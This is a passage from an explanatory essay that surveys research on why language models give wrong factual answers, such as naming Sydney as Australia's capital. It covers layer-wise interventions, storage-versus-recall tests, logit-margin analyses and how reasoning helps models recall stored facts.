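Finally, they blocked Llama-3's attention to the sentence in layers 17 and 24 for 1,000 prompts on which the sentence had determined the answer. The average probability of answers like "Japanese" fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of answers like "French" rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. The preferred answer flipped in 465 cases. Blocking it in two random layers instead had about a third of the effect. In another 1,000 prompts, where the question had determined the answer, blocking attention to the question in layers 17 and 24 flipped the preferred answer in 225 cases.

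This is good evidence for the weak reading, because changing a cue changed the answer, the cue's influence passed through a particular route, and weakening that route helped the rival answer. More than half of the answers didn't flip, so other layers must also contribute. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since the irrelevant sentence determined the top answer in 24% of prompts for Llama-3 70B and 25% for the 8B version.

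The error still differs from naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because the cue came from the prompt and not from Sydney's fame in the training data. The model also kept the relation, giving a language when asked for one, but took the country from the wrong subject. In this respect the error is closer to the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question about Moses with a fact about Noah.

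### Does the tempting answer come first?

In Kahneman's account of human judgement, a quick answer comes first and a slower check may correct it. A model's layers might follow the same order, with early layers favouring Sydney as Australia's capital and later ones replacing it with Canberra. The mid-sized OLMo-2 model that Hu and colleagues tested showed roughly this pattern, favouring big cities partway through its layers and capitals by the end.

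A diagram in *DoLa*, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), gives a similar picture for Washington state. The probability of Seattle, the largest city, stays high in every layer, while that of Olympia, the capital, rises in the later ones. The diagram illustrates a single question, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. DoLa uses the idea to correct answers. It compares the final layer with an earlier one and scores each reasonably likely token v by

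log p_final(v) − log p_earlier(v)

Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.5 in both layers, while Olympia rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Seattle scores 0 and Olympia scores log 6, or 1.79, so the method picks Olympia.

DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers on TruthfulQA that were both truthful and informative from 27% to 41%. It did less well when Yu and colleagues tried it with Llama-2 on questions people had typed into Google. The model then correctly answered reworded versions of 27% of the questions it had previously missed, but kept only 70% of its correct answers. Later layers may often add factual information, but favoring words that become more probable in those layers can also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

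Gupta and colleagues studied early guesses more systematically, using passages from Wikipedia. For each layer, they used an existing translator, trained for that layer, to estimate which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time. Only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. By the last layer, the model had replaced roughly 80% of these early guesses.

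The early guesses are words like "the", which are common in all text, rather than words like "Sydney", which are common in text about Australia. A first-layer guess of "the" therefore means that the model has done little with the sentence so far, not that it has answered an easier question.

Their results also affect how far we can trust the study by Yu and colleagues, who read the layers without trained translators. When Gupta and colleagues tried that simpler method, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead, and they argue that it can't read those layers properly. To check their own method, they retrained a translator with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent early guess. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate, particularly in early layers. In some of their enrichment errors, the right answer could have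 been present in a form the method missed.

For factual recall, Gupta and colleagues mainly tracked correct answers. A single-token answer first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25. When the answers were wrong, the first token of a longer answer needed no more layers than a single-token answer. They suggest that wrong facts may take less effort to recall. That would fit a theory that models give whichever answer is easier to recall, but they didn't test that theory, and the right and wrong answers came from different questions.

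*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes cases in which the right answer was among the model's top five candidates until about three layers from the end, and a wrong answer connected with the subject then rose sharply in the last two layers. On a question about Waterloo, the right answer, Belgium, fell from 2nd place to 18th, and the model answered France with a probability of 99%. In another case the wrong answer was Saskatoon, the largest city in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan but not its capital. This looks much like the Sydney error, with the famous city rising only in the last layers. For obscure facts, such as the founding year of the University of San Diego, the right answer never reached the top 50 in any layer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs.

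*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines 73 clips that an audio model interpreted correctly from the recording but not from its own written caption, which had left out the decisive sound. When the model used the caption, a wrong answer usually became dominant at about the depth where right answers normally emerge. Later layers never corrected it because the caption lacked the necessary information.

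A tempting wrong answer can thus rank first from the early layers, appear in the middle layers, or overtake the right answer in the last layers. Early and late layers don't correspond neatly to Kahneman's fast and slow thinking.

### Right subject, wrong relation

The closest match to the strong reading comes from very small models trained on invented facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can store several facts about the same subject. In their account, the subject's vector contains all the answers, and the MLP uses the relation to select one.

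For Australia, the vector could have one block of numbers that stands for Canberra, another for Sydney and another for English. If the relation is "capital", the selector reads the first block, and if it is "largest city", the second. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can work with vectors whose length is proportional to

R × log N

where R is the number of relations and N the number of subjects. Doubling the number of relations doubles the length needed, but doubling the number of subjects adds much less.

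If the vector is too short, the blocks have to share space. The selector then gets a mixture of the subject's answers and may give the wrong one. If this account is right, a model whose vectors are too short should tend to answer with another fact about the right subject.

To test this, the researchers trained single-layer models on 65,536 facts, covering 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. They assigned the answers at random from one shared pool, so no relation could help the model predict another. They also trained comparison models in which each subject had a random vector that stayed fixed during training, so those models had to store the facts in their other weights.

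| Subject vectors | Length | Accuracy | Errors that were correct for another relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% |

In 84% of its errors, the model gave an answer that was correct for another of the same subject's relations. That is more than 200 times the 0.37% expected by chance, since only 15 of the 4,095 possible wrong answers belong to the subject's other relations. Only about 3% of errors had the right relation but a similar subject. The comparison models made far fewer wrong-relation errors at similar levels of accuracy, so the pattern depends on how the model stores its facts and not just on how many it gets wrong.

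Under the theories of Wang and colleagues and of Guo and Li, limited storage makes no particular wrong answer more likely when the facts are unrelated. The facts here were also unrelated, but the errors were far from random. Limited storage can therefore make a model more likely to give another answer about the same subject, even when no general rule connects the two relations.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran causal tests of the selector. They altered a subject's vector so that it encoded a new answer for one relation. The model then gave the new answer for that relation, and its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same. They also froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and calculated vectors to encode them. The old selector retrieved many of the new facts without further training. These tests support the account of how recall works, but the researchers ran them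 on models with enough space and didn't intervene on the errors themselves.

The results only partly match the strong reading. In the model with vectors of length 48, the right answer had 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's 15 other answers together had 34%. When the model was wrong, the right answer typically still ranked third out of 4,096. The model seems to have combined support for several answers instead of switching cleanly to another question. The answer it gave was correct for a different relation, as on the strong reading, but support for the right answer still affected the probabilities, as on the weak reading.

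The experiment also had no easier attribute. Each subject had one random answer for each relation, and no answer was more famous than the rest. In a real model, Sydney's prominence might make its part of the mixture stronger, but the experiment couldn't test that.

Large models seem to store facts in a partly similar way. For five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues trained simple formulas that could often identify facts about a person, company or building from its vector alone. They leave the errors of such models to future work, but suggest a resemblance to hallucinations in which a model confuses one capital with another. However, answering "Wellington" when asked for Australia's capital keeps the relation and changes the subject, and errors of that kind were rare in their experiment.

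### Which errors answer another question?

Only the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues compares models' answers with a chance rate and shows that they regularly give answers that are correct for another relation. Some of the extraction errors in Yu and colleagues' study may also be correct answers for another relation, since Llama-2 often seemed to ignore the relation in the question. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare the wrong answers with other facts about the subject, and an answer can be associated with a subject without being the answer to any particular question about it.

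The irrelevant-sentence experiment shows the influence of a cue, and its interventions make it the strongest causal evidence from full-sized models. Associated errors also show a cue's influence, but the evidence is less specific, because blocking the subject's name shows that the name mattered but not which property of the subject led to the answer.

Enrichment errors and unassociated errors fit neither reading well. They look more like guesses by a model that has learned little about the subject. In Cheang and colleagues' study, such errors outnumbered associated ones by more than five to one. The ratio may differ for questions like the one about Australia, because Australia is so well known.

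To find out, researchers could apply Ravfogel and colleagues' way of sorting errors to ordinary models. They would collect wrong answers about capitals and count how many were correct for another relation, such as the largest city or the former capital. The rate of matches expected by chance would be harder to calculate than for random facts. A country has only a few well-known cities, and one city may be the right answer to several questions, so even a careless guess would often be correct for another relation.

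## Does the model hold the right answer, and does longer reasoning recover it?

A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney may never have learned that it is Canberra, in which case it can only guess. If the model has learned this, the error fits attribute substitution better, but the model may still have guessed because it didn't recall Canberra when asked.

### Separating storage from recall

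*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the passage that comes before a fact and let it finish the sentence. One passage describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops just before the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson. A second version of the passage ends with a direct question about the name. The model answered each version eight times without reasoning. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either version were right.

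To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two asked which band Paterson had formed with members of Friends Again. In each pair, one question was worded much like Wikipedia and the other was phrased more naturally. A model passed only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time. Each model took the test with and without reasoning.

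| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled without reasoning | Stored and recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having stored them. Reasoning cut this share to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse than the older GPT-5. The largest Gemma model had stored over five times as many facts as the smallest, but it also had more stored facts that it couldn't recall. These results date from early 2026, and later models may do better.

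The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of the two storage tests but must get all four recall questions right. The passages, which average 116 words, also give the model a lot of help. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that wouldn't be easy to guess from the passage. When they raised the required share of right answers to 99%, nearly all the facts still counted as stored in the leading models. Even so, a fact counts as stored in this study if the model can produce it with plenty of context.

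The study shows that leading models often have the right answer when they fail to give it. Its more important limit for the Sydney error is that it doesn't analyse which wrong answers the models gave, so it doesn't show whether a more famous name replaced the right one.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall depended heavily on how well known the subject was. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

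This pattern fits the weak reading of attribute substitution, since weaker support for the right answer would make the model more likely to give a different one. But it also fits limited storage, because a model may have stored a rare fact just well enough to produce it after a long passage, and not well enough to answer a short question.

GPT-5 also recalled more of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order in the Wikipedia text (82.9%) than when the order was reversed (74%). This resembles the "reversal curse", a known weakness where a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked about B. But the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. When they had four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

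Reversing the question could help study the Sydney error. The answer to "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" must be a country, which rules out "Sydney". A model that answers "Australia" to this question but "Sydney" to the usual one has some link between Canberra and Australia. A multiple-choice test is a less direct check, because the model might rule out the other options without knowing the answer.

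### How close does the right answer come to winning?

Tests like these can show that a fact was available, but not how close it came to being the answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured this inside 13 open models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions about matters such as birthplaces and the authors of books. For each one, they calculated the selection margin just before the model wrote the first token of its answer:

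margin = z(right token) − z(strongest rival)

This is the same as the comparison between Canberra and Sydney, except that the wrong answer is whichever other token has the highest logit, excluding punctuation and similar tokens. If the margin is negative, the model gives a wrong token a higher logit than the right one.

Ruscio and Thompson then looked for the right answer in the model's middle layers. They called it readable, or decodable, if its first token scored higher than up to eight decoys, which were the right answers to other questions about the same relation. For Australia's capital, the decoys might include Paris and Tokyo. They used three methods to read the layers, with these results for failures in the eight models they mainly studied:

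| Method | Failures with a decodable right answer |
|---|---|
| Converting the vector directly into logits | 23–42% |
| Using a translator trained for each layer | 33–43% |
| Using a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys | 27–31% |
| All three methods agree | 10–16% |
| Control: the same probe trained with randomly chosen "right" answers | 10–15% |

With eight decoys, the right answer would come first by chance one time in nine, or 11%. The control is close to that, and all three methods do clearly better. So in a substantial minority of failures, the model had some information that favoured the right answer.

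That information could be vague. The decoys don't have to include the wrong answer that the model gave. A model might rank Canberra above Paris and Tokyo because it associates Canberra with Australia, while ranking Sydney above all of them in every layer. The right answer would then count as decodable even though the model never ranked it first.

### Does frequency tip the balance?

To see whether common words have a head start, Ruscio and Thompson split each logit into two parts. They averaged the model's final vectors over all the questions and calculated the logits that this average vector would give. This is the baseline, which is the same for every question. The remainder is specific to the question. The margin splits in the same way:

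margin = (baseline of right token − baseline of rival) + (specific part of right token − specific part of rival)

An invented example shows how a head start could matter:

| City | Baseline | Specific to the question | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Sydney | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The question itself favours Canberra by 2, but Sydney starts 3 ahead and wins by 1.

In the eight main models, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures. Some of this is expected, because the wrong token is by definition the highest-scoring wrong one, and a token with a high baseline is more likely to score highest. Baselines also tended to be higher for tokens that are common in ordinary text, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57.

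Ruscio and Thompson then removed the part of the final vector most closely associated with token frequency. If frequency were the main cause of the errors, this should have corrected many of them. The removal made the right token the top prediction in only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size. In five newer Qwen3 models, it corrected about 1% of failures, no more than the random change did.

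This is evidence against only one kind of fame being the whole cause. Ruscio and Thompson measured how often tokens appear in general text, which corresponds to overall frequency. Sydney's close association with Australia would mostly belong to the question-specific part, which would remain after removing the frequency direction. They also counted tokens rather than names, so "San" would be common even in the name of an obscure city.

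### A weak right answer or a strong rival?

Two other changes to the final vector were more informative. The first raised support for the right token to its typical level when the model succeeds, which made the right token win in 83–92% of failures in the eight main models and 47–85% in the Qwen3 models. The second set the rival's support to the level typical of rivals when the model succeeds, which made the right token win in only 3–8% of failures in the eight main models.

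The results suggest that weakening the strongest wrong answer, such as Sydney, was usually not enough because the right answer, such as Canberra, had too little support to come first even without it. Perhaps another wrong token would then have come first. The models were small and answered only 14–28% of these difficult questions correctly. A model that knows Australia well might give Canberra more support and have only one strong wrong answer.

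The success of boosting the right token doesn't show that the model held the right answer, because the same boost would probably make an arbitrary wrong city win too. When Ruscio and Thompson compared failures with similar margins, the boost worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the right answer was decodable than when it wasn't. Even after the boost to the first token, only 31–38% of the failures ended in a correct full answer.

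They found better evidence that models store the facts by changing only a prompt's format and instructions. In each of the eight models, they found between 18 and 45 cases in which one format led to the right answer and another didn't. About three quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the vector at the final position from the successful prompt into the failing one. The right token then scored highest in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the vector came from a different question. The high success rate isn't surprising, because the vector may already contain the chosen answer by that depth. But the result does mean that the format had affected the outcome earlier in the computation.

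Ruscio and Thompson have also withdrawn a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that some models fail because the right answer is weak and others because a rival answer is strong. They had processed the final vectors incorrectly. In the corrected results, both kinds of failure occur within the same model.

### Errors that another wording corrects

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses rewording to sort errors into types. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions, then reworded the ones the models got wrong and asked them again. They also varied the instructions and how randomly the model chose its words. They called an error a semantic illusion if the model got the question right in at least one attempt, and a confabulation if every attempt was wrong and the model never expressed doubt. A third group contained questions that the model never got right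 but answered at least once with something like "I don't know".

The table shows the results with ten rewordings, first with instructions that only asked for an answer, and then with an added instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know":

| Type of error | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by at least one attempt | 62% | 64% |
| Always wrong and never in doubt | 36% | 4% |
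| Never right, but in doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

Rewording seems to matter much more here than it did for Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant difference between their two wordings in any of 104 comparisons. But they compared averages, which stay the same if a new wording corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. They also used only two wordings of each question, while the error types depend on whether any of many attempts succeeds.

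### Could one right answer be luck?

With enough attempts, even a model that is guessing will sometimes be right. If each guess is independent and has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5%, this is 40% with ten attempts and 79% with 30. A model that repeats the same wrong guess will be right by luck less often, but varying the instructions and settings as well as the wording gives it more chances.

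For a typical correctable error, the model answered about four (Llama, 13%) or five (Gemma, 17%) of 30 rewordings correctly. Picking at random from six or seven plausible answers would produce a similar score. Many trivia questions have far more plausible answers than that, so luck probably doesn't explain all the successes. But the researchers don't report how often guessing alone would have succeeded, so it's hard to say how many of the 62–64% were facts the model had stored.

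They do provide evidence that the new wordings contained no hints. On average, rewording a question hardly changed the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They also tested existing methods for correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original question. The methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the correctable errors and 4% of the persistent ones. This difference shows that the labels are useful, but lucky guesses could also produce it, because almost any method that makes a model try again will help if the model often guesses right when asked again.

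Requiring more than one right answer protects better against lucky guesses. A model with a 20% chance of being right each time has an 83% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right, but only a 1% chance of getting at least five right. This makes the threshold that Calderon and colleagues use more convincing, though it still can't rule out a consistent lucky guess, such as naming the largest city when asked for the capital of France.

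The capital of Australia would be a good test case. Suppose a model usually answers "Sydney" but sometimes names another city when the question is reworded. If it is guessing by city size, its second choice should be Melbourne. If it names Canberra much more often than Melbourne, it has probably stored something about which city is the capital.

### Does permission to say "I don't know" help?

Allowing the model to express doubt reduced confident, persistent errors from 36% to 4%, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. But a question no longer counted as one of these errors if the model said "I don't know" in any attempt, even if it gave a confident wrong answer to the original question and to most of the rewordings.

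The table also can't show whether permission helps with correctable errors. A question stays in that group if any attempt is right, even if the model says "I don't know" every other time. The instruction added attempts without removing any, so the group's share could only stay the same or rise. It rose from 62% to 64%.

These errors are the most relevant to substitution, because the model may have the right answer. Permission to express doubt may not prevent them, since the refusal training that Cheang and colleagues tried worked mainly on blind guesses. A model that says "Sydney" because of a strong association may not express any doubt.

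The few persistent errors that remained after permission were also hard to detect. Uncertainty-based methods missed 50% of them, compared with 34% of the persistent errors that occurred without permission.

### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

If a model has stored a fact, reasoning can often help the model recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of those it hadn't stored. Reasoning also made these models more consistent. The Gemma models, which the researchers simply told to think step by step, became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently, so their reasoning looks more like trying out different guesses.

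Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Longer reasoning can help a model answer a question such as who wrote a book, though it isn't obvious why, since there is nothing to calculate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They took up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning improved this score for all three models on both datasets. Both modes had the same number of attempts, so the gain didn't come from extra guesses. One dataset also made lucky guesses less likely by using only relations with many possible answers,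 such as a book's author or a person's spouse. The gain was no larger for questions that needed several steps than for simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped with recall.

Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows how often a single answer was right:

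| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The bottom row leaves out a few questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the meaningless text seems to have provided most of the gain in single answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to hurt. Ordinary reasoning kept a clearer advantage when the researchers counted success over many attempts.

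The rest of the benefit came from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the improvement over many attempts, and more than filler of the same length did. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. With reasoning off, it answered correctly when given the earlier kings' names, but named the seventh king when given the same amount of filler.

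Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in people, where thinking about one idea makes related ideas easier to recall. In the Sydney error, remembering Parliament House should make Canberra easier to recall, but remembering the Opera House could do the same for Sydney. Priming's benefit therefore depends on whether the recalled facts are more closely connected to the right answer or the wrong one.

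### When the intermediate facts are false

The supporting facts a model recalls can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web to check the facts in the model's reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

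Hard questions could explain much of this, because they make both the intermediate facts and the final answer more likely to be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for one dataset and 0.86 for the other, where 1 would mean no difference. If the line passes near the origin, a model that answers a question correctly in 80% of attempts without false facts would do so in about 67–69% of attempts with them. The researchers didn't insert the false facts, so in some cases a false fact may have been a sign that the attempt was already going wrong rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

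Keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The gain is modest, and the method needs a web search to check each fact. The same search could probably find the answer. The researchers suggest rewarding models for reasoning from true facts during training instead.

### Recalling more or noticing the wrong question

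Calderon and colleagues compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but can't produce it. Thinking about related things often helps them recall it. They keep looking because they know they haven't found the answer, whereas people who substitute one attribute for another already have an answer and usually see no reason to look further.

Correcting a substitution therefore takes a different kind of reflection. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong needs to reread the question rather than recall more facts. Similarly, a model that has answered "Sydney" would need to check its answer against the question, which asked for Australia's capital rather than its largest city.

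The reasoning that Gekhman and colleagues examined doesn't look much like a model noticing that it has swapped the question. The model rarely worked through a problem step by step. More often it listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described a search it couldn't carry out. Listing possible answers could let the model compare each one with the question. But repeating "Let me think", which expresses no doubt about the question, also improved recall, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the model writing down that it has noticed a mistake, though it may still make some comparison internally. The improvement on the car-wash question when the model first had to describe the task is closer to noticing a swapped question.

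To help distinguish trouble recalling the capital from answering the wrong question, researchers could take capitals that a model gets wrong without reasoning and add one of three short texts of equal length: related facts about the country that mention neither the capital nor the model's wrong answer, a reminder that a capital isn't always the largest city, or filler. The related facts should help most if the model had trouble recalling the capital, and the reminder should help most if it had answered the wrong question. For Australia, the reminder also makes the model less likely to guess Sydney, so the researchers would need to check that it switched to Canberra and not to Melbourne, and that it still gave Paris as the capital of France.
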